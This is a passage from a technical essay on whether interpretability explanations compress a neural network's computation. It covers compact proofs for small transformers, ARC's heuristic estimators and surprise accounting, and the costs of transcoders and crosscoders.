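The measure also assumes that the structure described in the explanation is correct, so a false explanation can score as well as a true one, and we can distinguish them only by using the bound.

The details of particular proofs are better evidence. Gross and colleagues could not find a bound for the copying matrix that took little compute to calculate, which they connect with not understanding how the matrix's weights produce copying. They also found that replacing every row of the direct path's matrix with the average row hardly changed the bound, so the direct path must depend very little on the last number. They concede that none of the proofs led to a qualitatively new insight about the networks.

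The count of 12,800 exceeds the network's 8,320 weights (128 for the positions, 2,048 for the vocabulary, 4,096 in the attention head and 2,048 for the output). The cubic proof's tables have more entries than the network has weights because multiplying two thin matrices gives a large square one. This explanation contains more numbers than the network, yet it removes nearly all of the work of checking the network.

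### Faithfulness at a fixed length

A fairer test holds the length of the proof fixed and varies how well the explanation fits. The proofs with low-rank attention allow this, since the 151 networks differ in how close their attention matrices are to rank one. Gross and colleagues plotted tightness against the ratio of the first two singular values and found that the bound was tighter where the rank-one explanation was more faithful. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the fitted line is

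tightness = 0.00020 × ratio + 0.44

with an R² of 0.41, so the ratio accounts for about two fifths of the variation between networks. The effect is modest. The ratio has a standard deviation of 130, so a network one standard deviation above the average gets a bound about 2.6 percentage points tighter. On Max-of-10 and Max-of-20 with the same vocabulary, the R² drops to 0.23 and 0.22.

This result also follows partly from how C bounds the error. C uses the largest singular value of whatever the rank-one piece leaves out, so a larger leftover loosens the bound. But a measure of explanations should respond to what they leave out, and more familiar tests often don't. The usual test is ablation, which means removing the parts that are unimportant according to the explanation and checking whether performance drops. Gross told Filan he thought keeping only the rank-one piece improved the network,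 so the explanation would get a perfect score on this test. C's bound instead has to cover the case where the leftover takes the most damaging values, which Gross and colleagues call a pessimal ablation.

Pooling all the strategies reverses the relationship, and proofs that use more understanding have worse bounds. Gross and colleagues identify this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. The researchers use more understanding to get shorter proofs, and shorter proofs have worse bounds. One explanation is therefore clearly better than another only if it gives a tighter bound at the same length, or the same bound at a shorter length.

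### Checking and finding

C needs a gap size for each combination of largest number, last number and number of fillers. Finding these gaps the straightforward way takes longer than running the network on every input. Gross and colleagues don't count that time. They supply the finished table of gaps with the proof, and count only storing it and checking that the gaps work. They treat singular values the same way, and count the work of confirming that the pieces multiply back to the original matrix.

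People normally judge a proof without counting the work it took to find it, and explanations can be judged the same way. Finding the factors of 8,051 might take dozens of trial divisions, but confirming that 83 × 97 is right takes one multiplication. Similarly, an account of the tides is no worse for having taken centuries to discover. If search counted, hardly any explanation of a network this small could take less computation than running all the inputs.

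Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, explain what makes this safe. Their version of C, which they call a verifier, receives the weights and a string that encodes the explanation. Its bound must be valid whatever the string contains. A string that only claims 99% accuracy doesn't improve the bound, because the verifier can't assume the claim is true. A very long string of hints doesn't help either, because reading it adds to the verifier's running time.

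These rules exclude false explanations and lookup tables, but they allow unintelligible explanations. The table of gaps contains thousands of numbers that came from a search, and it would shorten the proof just as much if nobody had ever looked at it. Gross sees this as an advantage. He told Filan that he wanted a target that a powerful optimiser couldn't satisfy by cheating, so that people could grade explanations written by AI systems. A short proof would contain the understanding, but someone would still have to extract it from the proof.

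### The weights set a floor

The shortest description of a perfect Max-of-4 network is "it returns the largest number". Gross raised this with Filan as a problem for anyone who wants to compress the network itself, because the description gives what the network computes but not how. It would fit any other network that does the same job just as well. C has to read these particular 8,320 weights to prove anything about them.

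Gross therefore treats the number of weights plus the number of data points as the target for an explanation. Running the network on all the data takes roughly the product of the two. For the four-layer language model with 28 million weights and a billion tokens of text, the sum is just over a billion, compared with 5.6 × 10¹⁶ operations for the full trace. (In Max-of-4 a rule generates the inputs, so C doesn't even have to read them one by one.)

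The length of a proof therefore still depends on the size of the model, even when the trace is compressed. A proof about a network with a trillion weights takes at least a trillion operations, however simple the computation is. Compressing the trace only avoids multiplying the size of the network by the number of inputs. The proofs for Max-of-4 are also above the minimum of one operation per weight, since they take 2²¹ operations, or about 250 per weight.

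*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) reduces the computation to this minimum, up to a constant factor, for one part of a small network. The network adds two numbers as if on a clock with 59 hours, so 40 + 30 gives 11. There are 3,481 possible pairs. The hard part is a layer of 512 neurons that each replace negative values with zero, an operation called ReLU. Consecutive matrices can be merged into one, but not if there is a ReLU between them. Earlier researchers had described the layer's inputs and outputs, but had relied on running every pair of numbers for the step in between.

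Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral. The network represents the two numbers a and b as angles. Each neuron has its own shift φ in the angle it reads, and almost exactly twice that shift in the angle it writes. Adding up the neurons is then like adding up the areas of thin rectangles under a curve, and the exact area, for φ from −π to π, is

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

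Here c is a candidate answer and k is one of the few frequencies the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum.

Running the layer on every pair means evaluating neurons about 1.8 million times. With the integral, C only has to bound the error in the rectangles' approximation of the area. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2 for any a, b or c, apart from a linear piece that Yip and colleagues handle separately, so the widths and positions of the rectangles limit the error for all the inputs at once. The amount of computation falls from the number of inputs times the number of weights in the layer to the sum of the two, which they call the information-theoretic limit. They confirmed the interpretation on another 150 networks.

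The bound is loose. The aim was to prove that the error is smaller than the quantity the layer computes, which is enough to show that the integral is a meaningful account of the layer but not that it is a precise one. Gross, who worked on the project, told Filan that the bounds were "kind of bad". He said this was because he and his colleagues know where the network puts its rectangles, but not why the overestimates and underestimates cancel as well as they do. The most persuasive thing about compact proofs is that a loose bound can reveal a gap in an explanation that sounds complete, as the integral does.

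### Two explanations of the same network

Wu and colleagues used compact proofs to compare rival explanations. Their main networks take two rearrangements of five objects and output the result of doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs. Two earlier teams had studied networks of this kind and reached different conclusions about which algorithm the networks use.

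Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed. In their main example, the weights contain five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and each rearrangement of the objects swaps these points around. They use this structure to build an idealised network. By symmetry, the right answer in this network scores higher than the best wrong answer by the same margin for every pair, so one calculation covers all 14,400 pairs. The verifier bounds how far the real network's output scores can differ from the ideal ones. If the difference is too small to overturn the margin, the real network must also be right.

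The proof runs only three times faster than trying every pair, and it guarantees at least 95% accuracy for only 45% of the networks the researchers trained. The new explanation still has an advantage over the two earlier ones, from which they could not derive any meaningful bound. However, failing to find a proof is weaker evidence than proving that none exists.

The saving is small because, as Gross told Filan, the calculation on the idealised network takes almost no computation, and essentially all of the proof goes into bounding the difference between that network and the real one. He distinguishes between explaining how anything could do the task and explaining how this particular network does it. When the second explanation takes up nearly all of the proof, improving the first hardly changes the length. Proof length can therefore be a poor measure of how much of the algorithm someone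 has understood, even when it accurately measures how much of the network they have accounted for.

### Larger networks

More people have shown interest in this idea than have tried it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to test an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, however the explanation was produced. But people have written the proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls the key bottleneck for larger models. That paper looks for a way to derive proofs from a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary trained on several layers at once.

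Other recent work on formal guarantees mostly aims to show that an explanation is true over some region of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses automatic verification software to find circuits, the parts of a network responsible for some behaviour, with guarantees that hold over a continuous range of inputs. The software limits which networks the method can handle, and it still has difficulty with the largest models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) starts from an attention mechanism found on one input and proves that it persists for all inputs close by. It demonstrates how to use such certificates to remove attention heads in a network with 1,218 parameters. Neither paper measures how much of the work of running the network an explanation saves.

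Gross doesn't expect compact proofs about the large models companies deploy unless the companies train them to be easier to interpret. Without such training, he told Filan, the best one could do is run the model on the data and skip a few inputs that are nearly identical to others, such as the same word with different capitalisation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the Max-of-4 work, is more pessimistic. ARC's *formal verification heuristic explanations and surprise* describes provable guarantees for large networks as unworkable in the long term but a useful starting point for alternatives. One alternative is a heuristic explanation of the same Max-of-K networks, which doesn't have to assume the worst case for every part nobody understands because it isn't a proof.

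## What happens when part of a network has no short explanation?

A proof about a network has to cover the parts that nobody understands, including those that do nothing useful. In the Max-of-4 networks, one such part is the attention matrix minus its rank-one piece. The rank-one piece has a singular value of about 7,800, while the largest in the remainder is only about 13. The remainder doesn't seem to be useful, but the proof has to show that it never draws enough attention to a wrong number to change the answer.

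Gross and colleagues call this kind of remainder structureless noise. The attention matrix is the product of four smaller matrices. Multiplying them out and checking all 4,096 entries shows that the noise is small. A proof whose length stays proportional to the number of weights has to show this from the four matrices separately, which is much harder.

They removed the main directions from each of one network's four matrices, then tried several methods. The relevant measure is the largest difference between two entries in the same row, because the noise can favour one number over another by at most that much. The last column divides this difference by 7 because the useful piece of the matrix rises by about 7 from each number to the next.

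| Method | Largest difference within a row | Equivalent gap between numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply them into two matrices, then bound the product of the two | 7.94 | 1.1 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four | 43 | 6 |
| Bound the rows without multiplying any matrices | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes (Frobenius norms) of the four | 2,732 | 390 |

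The real noise is equivalent to about a quarter of a step, so it rarely matters. With a bound of 97, the proof can't rule out that the network attends to 40 instead of 50. The bound in the last row is useless, because no two of the 64 numbers are 390 apart. Gross and colleagues could guarantee about 64% accuracy for this network when they multiplied some of the matrices, but only about 29% when they multiplied none.

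### Why the bounds grow

Each bound has to allow for the worst combination of errors at every multiplication. Suppose a layer has 100 activations, each with an error of size 1, and every activation in the next layer sums them with weights of +0.1 or −0.1. If every error has the same sign as its weight, the total error is 100 × 0.1 = 10. If the signs are unrelated, most of the errors cancel, and the total is typically about √100 × 0.1 = 1. After four such layers, the worst-case error is 10⁴ = 10,000, while the typical error is still about 1.

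A layer usually doesn't produce the errors that would do the most harm in the next one, so the real error may never come close to 10,000. Showing this requires knowing how the layers fit together. Gross and colleagues had no such explanation for the four attention matrices, and they suspect that often no short explanation exists that a person could understand.

Filan asked Gross why he didn't just multiply the matrices out. Gross agreed that this wouldn't take too much computation, even in a large network. But most networks have non-linear functions between their matrices, so one would have to consider every way these functions could interact, which is about as much work as running the network on every input.

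Gross's simplest example of the difficulty is a collection of random vectors. In a space with many dimensions, such vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular to each other, but confirming this for a particular collection requires checking every pair. For a thousand directions in a fifty-dimensional space, as in Bushnaq's animal example, that means 499,500 pairs and about 25 million multiplications, although the directions contain only 50,000 numbers. Gross said that unless someone had chosen the vectors systematically, a faster check would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science.

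Choosing the vectors systematically makes their overlaps easy to check. For example, in a four-dimensional space we can add the diagonals ½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1) and ½(1, −1, −1, 1) to the four axes. The diagonals are perpendicular to one another, and each has an overlap of ½ or −½ with every axis. The same pattern works in much larger spaces, so there is no need to check the pairs one by one.

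Gross hopes to use this kind of derandomisation on networks by rearranging them so that whatever works on average works systematically. He also advises projects that fine-tune networks to suppress noise that does nothing. Fine-tuning can't remove all the noise, because some of the noise in one part of a network comes from other parts that are doing something important. Both methods change the network, so the proof would be about the new network instead of the one we wanted to explain.

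Filan suggested keeping the network and checking a random sample of the entries in the product. Gross liked the idea, although he hadn't worked out how to combine the results when several paths through a network share the same matrices. Sampling can show that most entries are small, but it easily misses rare exceptions. If 1% of the entries were large, a sample of fifty would miss all of them about 60% of the time.

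### Presuming independence

ARC instead proposes to stop requiring a proof. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out the idea in a 2022 paper, *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, which Xu discussed with Filan (2023). They wanted to formalize heuristic arguments, the informal reasoning mathematicians use to guess an answer before they can prove it. Mathematicians reasoning this way often presume that two quantities are independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise.

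Twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, are a good example. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime for about one n in 190. But they are not independent, because n + 2 is odd whenever n is, and accounting for this doubles the estimate. A similar argument about divisibility by 3 lowers it by a quarter, and the arguments for all the larger primes bring it to about one in 145. Each argument improves the estimate, though none of this is a proof.

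ARC compares a program that does this, called a heuristic estimator, to a proof verifier. A verifier takes a statement and a purported proof and checks whether the proof is valid, while a heuristic estimator takes a mathematical expression and some arguments about it and returns an estimate. In the example with four layers, the estimator would put the error at about 1, unless one of the arguments contained a reason for the signs to line up.

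### Counting surprise

Once the proof is gone, there has to be another way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes adding up two quantities:

total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise in the behaviour, given the explanation

The surprise of an event with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of one bit. A better explanation has a lower total in bits.

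A circuit has eight inputs, each true or false. Its left half combines all eight through a tree of seven gates, and its right half does the same with another seven. A final gate combines the two halves. Each gate is AND or OR, and each half may negate any of its inputs first. We run the circuit on all 256 possible combinations of inputs, and it outputs true every time.

Without an explanation, every output is like a coin toss, and the total is 256 bits. We might notice that the final gate is an OR. Stating this takes one bit, since the gate could have been an AND. If the two halves of the circuit feeding the gate are independent and each is true half the time, the circuit should output TRUE three quarters of the time, so each TRUE now takes only 0.415 bits. The total falls to 1 + 106 = 107 bits.

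The right half is the left half with every AND and OR swapped, and it negates exactly the inputs that the left does not. The halves therefore always give opposite answers, so one of them is always true. This requires seven gates and eight inputs to match, which takes 15 bits. The final gate takes one more bit, for a total of 16, and the circuit's behaviour is then no longer surprising at all.

This is the two-part code L(H) + L(D|H) again, with the explanation as the hypothesis and the circuit's behaviour as the data. The total also depends on the choice of code. If each gate could have been any of four types, it would take two bits to specify instead of one, and the total would be 24 bits.

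The explanation has to be about this particular circuit. The hypothesis "always TRUE" would compress the 256 outputs to almost no bits, but it doesn't explain why the circuit behaves that way. Surprise accounting therefore rules out explanations of a Max-of-4 network like "it returns the largest number".

Like other description lengths, the total doesn't include running time. Including it wouldn't make much difference in this example, because checking the mirror image takes 16 comparisons, while running the circuit on every input takes 3,840 gate operations. In a large network, an explanation with very little surprise could still require an enormous amount of computation to produce an estimate.

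### Competing with random sampling

ARC's current test does count computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from the usual way to estimate a network's average output, which is to run it on random inputs and take the mean. With 1/ε² inputs, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. For ε = 0.01, that means 10,000 forward passes. ARC conjectures that for every network there is an explanation from which an estimator can do at least as well in the same time, up to a constant factor:

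(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² · variance

The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", which ARC admits it can't define formally. Roughly, it must reason from the structure of the network, without assuming that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones. Suppose the only argument available gives an average output of 0, and the estimator then runs the network on a hundred of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Its new estimate should be 100/2ⁿ, whereas random sampling would give 1. If the network does always output 1, the explanation has to show why.

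An explanation could let the estimator succeed just by containing the answer. To prevent this, ARC requires the estimator to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the same network, and it allows the explanation to be at most a constant factor longer than the list of weights.

The limit is generous, since the explanation can be as long as the network. It can also be just as incomprehensible to people, because an algorithm will read it. Under this test, as with compact proofs, an explanation is better the more computation it saves. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this work, Jacob Hilton of ARC presented the conjecture as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

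ARC wants such estimates because sampling is infeasible for rare disasters. Suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to estimate the disaster's probability. Someone who knew the three conditions could estimate each condition's probability separately, using about three million inputs in total, and multiply the results.

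### Results on random networks

By the end of 2025, ARC had methods that competed with sampling on several mathematical problems, such as estimating the permanent of a random matrix of 1s and −1s. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) contains the first full result on neural networks. The task was to estimate each output's average over normally distributed inputs. The networks were untrained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights, which have plain layers and no attention.

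The algorithm calculates how each layer changes the distribution of the inputs, without running the network. A neuron in the first layer adds up normal inputs, so its value before the ReLU is also normal. If that value has mean 0 and variance 2, its average after the ReLU is 1/√π, or about 0.56. In later layers the values are only approximately normal, so the algorithm also tracks cumulants. The first cumulants are the averages, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far a distribution is from normal. Tracking more of them takes more computation but gives a better estimate.

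Wu and colleagues proved that for a fixed depth and a small enough error ε, their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², where n is the width of the network. Sampling takes n²/ε², which is n times as long. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. In networks of width 256, using the same number of operations, the algorithm's error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers and about 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight, the most detailed version of the algorithm did worse than sampling.

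The advantage was larger for rare events. The researchers changed a network with four hidden layers so that its average output was the probability of exceeding a threshold. Using about as many operations as 5,695 forward passes, their algorithm estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error below 30%. A sample of 5,695 inputs would almost never contain such an event.

I think this is the clearest evidence so far that one can compress the computation without compressing the model. In this setup, a network with four hidden layers of width 256 has 327,680 weights, all drawn independently at random, so they can't be written down much more briefly at a given precision. The algorithm still estimates the average output with far less computation than sampling, even though structureless weights like these are so difficult for proofs. However, it only gives averages, and it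 wouldn't help anyone follow what the network does on a single input.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the algorithms often take more wall-clock time than sampling because nobody has optimised them for the hardware. More importantly, they rely on the weights being random. Training can make particular higher cumulants important, and the algorithms would have no way to identify which ones to track.

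For trained models, the evidence is weaker. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compared ways to estimate how often a transformer produces a particular rare token. Methods that extrapolate from the model's activations did better than plain sampling. The best methods used importance sampling, which oversamples inputs likely to produce the token and then corrects for the bias, but it still requires running the model.

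One of ARC's ideas for trained networks is to find a more structured distribution from which the weights look like a random draw. ARC describes this distribution as an efficient compression of the weights. The estimator would then treat whatever is left as random. So a shorter description of the model might make it possible to save computation, although ARC doesn't think the idea works quite as stated.

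### Losing the guarantee

A heuristic estimate that assumes independence may miss a pattern in the noise, whereas a proven bound on a Max-of-4 network holds however the noise behaves. Such an estimate would have been slightly wrong about the attention noise. Gross and colleagues replaced the remaining entries of the four matrices with random numbers of the same typical size and multiplied the matrices together, repeating this a hundred times. The largest difference within a row averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The real figure of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher, so the noise has some structure.

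Still, 1.31 is much closer to the truth than the bound of 97, so it describes the network better. But 1.31 is too low, and the bound can never be too low. Our choice between them should depend on whether anything, including the training process, could have selected for errors in the dangerous direction.

Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, concedes that an estimator based on independence assumptions could perform terribly. ARC replies that when such an assumption fails, there must be a reason, which someone could add to the explanation. For twin primes, one such reason is that n + 2 is odd whenever n is. ARC calls this conjecture the no-coincidence principle. Even if it is true, we can't tell from the estimate that an argument is missing. We can use surprise accounting to detect the gap for behaviour we have already seen, because some of that behaviour remains surprising without the argument.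 Surprise accounting is much less help with a rare failure that nobody has observed.

ARC also hopes to recover a different kind of guarantee. If an algorithm builds the explanation while the network is training, a theorem could limit the estimator's average error over the random choices made in training. The theorem about random networks already has this form, with an average over random weights. The error could still be large for a particular network, because such a guarantee only limits the average.

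This version also requires trusting the explanation, which verifying a compact proof does not, so a powerful optimiser could produce a misleading one. ARC proposes to control where the explanation comes from by recording structure as training adds it to the weights. Winer admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to do this.

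## Can a dictionary larger than the network still be a compression?

ARC's test lets an explanation be about as long as the network it explains, but the dictionaries interpretability researchers train are often much longer. A transcoder, for example, is a sparse replacement for a layer. It takes in the layer's input, activates a few latents from a large dictionary and adds up their directions to approximate the layer's output. It can easily have thirty times as many weights as the layer, so it doesn't seem to compress the network.

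As Gross told Filan, such a replacement can still compress the trace, because "on each data point you have a lot less work to do". The amount of work saved depends mostly on how much computation it takes to identify the active latents.

### One layer, four measures

In a transformer that represents each token with 768 numbers, one layer's MLP might use one matrix to expand these to 3,072 hidden units and another to turn the hidden units back into 768 numbers. The MLP would then have 2 × 768 × 3,072 weights, or about 4.7 million. A transcoder that replaces it might have 98,304 latents, of which 50 are active on each token. The encoder, which determines the active latents, would have 75.5 million weights, and so would the decoder, which holds a direction for each latent.

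| What one counts | Original MLP | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Weights to store | 4.7 million | 151 million |
| Bits to send the output for one token | 6,144 | 1,015, once the receiver has the decoder |
| Multiplications per token, with the active latents already known | 4.7 million | 38,400 |
| Multiplications per token, including the search for active latents | 4.7 million | 75.5 million |

As a list of weights, the transcoder is 32 times longer than the MLP.

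The transcoder's sparse code compresses activations well. At 8 bits per number, the MLP's output takes 6,144 bits per token. Specifying which 50 latents are active, in any order, takes log₂(98,304 choose 50), or about 615 bits, and their strengths take another 400, for a total of about 1,015. (The simpler formula for MDL-SAEs specifies the latents one at a time and gives 1,229 bits in total.) The receiver also needs the decoder, which takes 604 million bits, but the code saves 5,129 bits per token, so the savings exceed the decoder's size after about 118,000 tokens. Over a billion tokens, the decoder adds less than one bit per token. These figures ignore the transcoder's errors.

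The last two rows of the table measure work. Adding up 50 directions of 768 numbers takes 38,400 multiplications, or 0.8% of the MLP's work, which is the saving Gross had in mind. But the encoder has to compare the input with all 98,304 latents to find those 50, which takes 16 times as much work as the MLP. An encoder with 6,144 latents, twice the number of hidden units, takes as much work as the MLP, and a more typical dictionary of 24,576 latents takes four times as much to search.

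Whether a larger dictionary is still a compression therefore depends on who has to find the latents. Someone reading about a single token gets a list of 50 latents from a computer that has already run the encoder, which is much less to follow than 3,072 hidden units. Someone who runs the transcoder in place of the MLP has to do the whole search. A proof verifier is in between, because it can accept the list as a hint but has to check it.

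A cleverer search might reduce the computation. Suppose someone could sort the latents into about 2,200 groups of 44 and use a single test per group to check whether any latent in it is active. In the worst case, the 50 active latents are all in different groups, and the search takes about 4,400 comparisons instead of 98,304. This would bring the computation down to 72% of the MLP's, a small reduction, but such tests may not exist.

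None of the four measures includes training the dictionary. Filan found it mysterious that this training is feasible, since an autoencoder can have about as many weights as the network and one might expect it to need as much data. Gross guessed that imitating a trained network is easier than learning from text, because the activations carry much more information, but he had no data on this. The training effort doesn't matter for a compact proof, because the time taken to find a proof doesn't count.

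### Turning a crosscoder into a proof

Gross's plan for checking the hint uses crosscoders. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced these in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* as a variant of sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A crosscoder reads and writes several layers at once, so a single list of active latents describes a token throughout the network.

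Gross told Filan that a crosscoder gets researchers very close to a proof almost automatically. The first step is to run the model on the whole dataset, encode the activations, and store each token's active latents and their strengths. This takes more work than running the model, but that work is part of finding the proof.

The verifier starts by assuming that the crosscoder is perfect. It decodes the stored latents to the last layer, converts the result into predictions, and calculates the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. This skips all the layers in between. In a small model, though, the conversion into predictions takes much of the computation. For a four-layer model of width 768 with a vocabulary of 50,000, it takes about 38 million multiplications per token and the layers take 28 million, so skipping the layers removes only about two fifths of the work.

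Next, the verifier decodes the stored latents to the first layer and measures how far the results are from the real token vectors, which it can look up in a table. It never runs the encoder. If the stored latents are wrong, this distance will be large and the bound will be poor, but the proof will still be valid, so the verifier doesn't need to search for the right latents itself.

Finally, the verifier has to bound how the error grows from layer to layer:

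error after a layer ≤ K · (error before it) + transition error

K is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. The transition error arises because the real layer, applied to the crosscoder's version of its input, doesn't produce exactly the crosscoder's version of its output.

Calculating the transition error for each token would mean running every layer on every token, which saves nothing. Gross instead runs each latent through the network separately and reuses the results for all the tokens in which it appears. This works only if the latents don't interact. Suppose one latent raises a neuron's input by 3 and another lowers it by 1. Together they give 2 after the ReLU, but run separately they give 3 and 0, which add up to 3. The proof has to allow for differences like this.

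Gross proposed bounding the interactions in pairs. At each neuron, one latent usually contributes the most, and the verifier can treat the contributions of the others as errors relative to it. Without pairs, the verifier couldn't account for which latent contributes the most. If 100 latents were active, it would have to treat 99 of them as errors and assume that each is at its largest. Triples would give tighter bounds than pairs but a longer proof.

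Checking every pair of n latents takes about n² forward passes. Brute force, which runs the model on the whole dataset, takes one forward pass per token, so on a billion tokens the proof can save work only if n is below about 31,600. With 98,304 latents, n² is 9.7 billion, and the proof takes nearly ten times as much work as brute force. Counting each pair only once halves this, which is still too much. A dictionary can therefore be too wide for this kind of proof, however few of its latents are active at a time.

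Gross told Filan that the bounds would almost certainly be vacuous unless the crosscoder had nearly as many latents as the dataset had data points, because the worst-case error grows quickly through the layers. With that many latents, checking the pairs would take far more work than running the model. He wanted to ignore the error growth, which he considered uninteresting, and use the interaction terms to measure what a crosscoder leaves unexplained.

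Results published in 2026 agree with his prediction. In *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, the researchers trained a crosscoder with 1,536 latents on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. The crosscoder reads and writes 17 places in the model, so it has about 40 million weights, compared with 28 million in four standard layers of the same width. The number of pairs is manageable, since n² is only 2.4 million and the training data contained 2.1 million stories. But the researchers couldn't get a non-vacuous bound for the full model, though they did for individual MLP layers.

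They also found that the assumption of separate latents fails badly. At an average neuron, the strongest latent supplied only 30% of the total input from latents, counting positive and negative contributions alike. When they trained crosscoders with a penalty on the other latents' contributions, the strongest latent's share rose to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 92% with an increase of about 25%. In the model's second layer, keeping only the strongest latent at each neuron preserved 63% of what the full reconstruction achieved, up from 10% without the penalty. Automatically generated descriptions fitted the latents about as well as they did without the penalty.

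This is progress towards latents that pass through a network separately, but it is far from a proof. Even with all the latents included, the reconstruction's quality fell from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last, on a scale where 0 is no better than deleting the MLP's output. The researchers also haven't derived the corresponding error terms for attention and normalisation, which a complete proof would need.

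### Splitting latents

A wider dictionary is harder to defend because its extra latents are often narrower versions of the old ones, not new discoveries. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders on a four-layer model whose MLPs have exactly the dimensions of the example above. They compared dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 latents and counted how many latents were active at least once per million tokens. The count grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. A separate check of the latents' directions confirmed that the extra latents came from splitting old ones. When they broke the weights into parts instead, extra capacity mostly went unused.

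In the extreme, a transcoder could have one latent for every data point and amount to a lookup table. The measures in the table above penalize this to very different degrees. Doubling the dictionary from 98,304 to 196,608 latents adds 50 bits to the code for each token. If the new latents are specific enough that three fewer latents are active on an average token, the code gets shorter overall. But doubling the dictionary also doubles the encoder's computation and quadruples the number of pairs in a crosscoder proof.

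Counting computation therefore discourages splitting much more strongly, provided the count includes the search or the interactions. If it includes only the decoder's work, it doesn't discourage splitting at all, because having one fewer active latent saves 768 multiplications, and a table with one active latent per token requires the least decoder computation of any dictionary. Gross's remark about having less work on each data point is also true of this table.

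### What the replacement loses

A model makes worse predictions with a sparse replacement such as a transcoder, but the comparison so far has assumed that the transcoder reproduces the MLP's output. The usual score, "loss recovered", makes this damage look small because it measures it against the damage from setting the activations to zero. Zeroing them is so destructive that almost any replacement scores above 90%.

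A more informative score is the share of its training compute the model had used when its loss first fell to the level it has with the replacement inserted. In 2024, OpenAI reported a score of 10% for an autoencoder with 16 million latents on a single layer of GPT-4, meaning that GPT-4 with the autoencoder inserted predicted text about as well as it had after a tenth of its training compute.

Bushnaq and colleagues used this score for their own method, which decomposes the weights of the whole model. The original model had a loss of 2.71. Their replacement had a loss of 2.84 to 3.02, depending on how they switched off unneeded parts, which corresponds to 27% to 8% of the original's training compute. If zeroing the activations had raised the loss to 10, the replacement at 3.02 would have a "loss recovered" of about 96%. They consider their result favourable compared with the GPT-4 autoencoder's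 because their replacement covers every layer, but the two original models may have had very different amounts of training for their size.

Errors also change the count of bits. Suppose the transcoder captures 90% of the variance in the MLP's output, and the sender has to transmit corrections until the output is as precise as before. The remaining error is about 0.32 times as large as the original variation, so each of the 768 numbers takes about 1.66 bits less than it would have, a saving of 1,276 bits. The sparse code costs 1,015 bits, which leaves a net saving of only about 260 bits per token instead of 5,129. Repaying the decoder then takes 2.3 million tokens. Below about 84% of the variance, the sparse code makes the exact message longer. (This assumes that the error is spread evenly over the 768 numbers.)

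Most of the apparent compression in the example therefore comes from allowing errors. This can be reasonable. MDL-SAE, for instance, sets a tolerance and ignores errors within it. But the choice of tolerance then matters more than the size of the dictionary.

Recent transcoders vary a lot in how much they lose. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), sparse replacements for the MLPs and attention layers of a chess model all captured more than 60% of the variance, though the attention replacements did worse in the middle layers. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs in FLUX.1[schnell], an image-generation model, with transcoders at once, left attention and normalisation alone, and added no error corrections. On 512 prompts, the new model produced qualitatively the same images as the original, though not identical ones. This supports the transcoders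 as a guide to what the model does, but it doesn't show that they account for all of it, because a viewer may not notice errors that would ruin a bound.

Training can reduce the loss, but it may also change what the latents mean. Researchers usually train transcoders to match each layer's output. Bushnaq and colleagues found that their weight-based method gave better predictions for a given sparsity than transcoders trained this way. This advantage disappeared when they trained the transcoders on the model's final output instead. But those transcoders overfitted to their training objective, and their latents were less coherent than the parts of the weights. The ordinary transcoders' latents had been about as coherent as those parts.

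### Random networks and random dictionaries

Even a faithful dictionary may describe the text more than it describes the network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on random versions of the same models. In one such version, they replaced each matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance.

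They had a language model describe what each latent responds to, then scored the latent by how well the model could use that description to judge whether highlighted tokens in new passages activated it. In many settings, especially with the larger models, latents from random networks scored about as well as latents from trained ones. Reconstruction measures were also similar. When they gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, the scores fell nearly to chance, so the test could detect a complete lack of structure.

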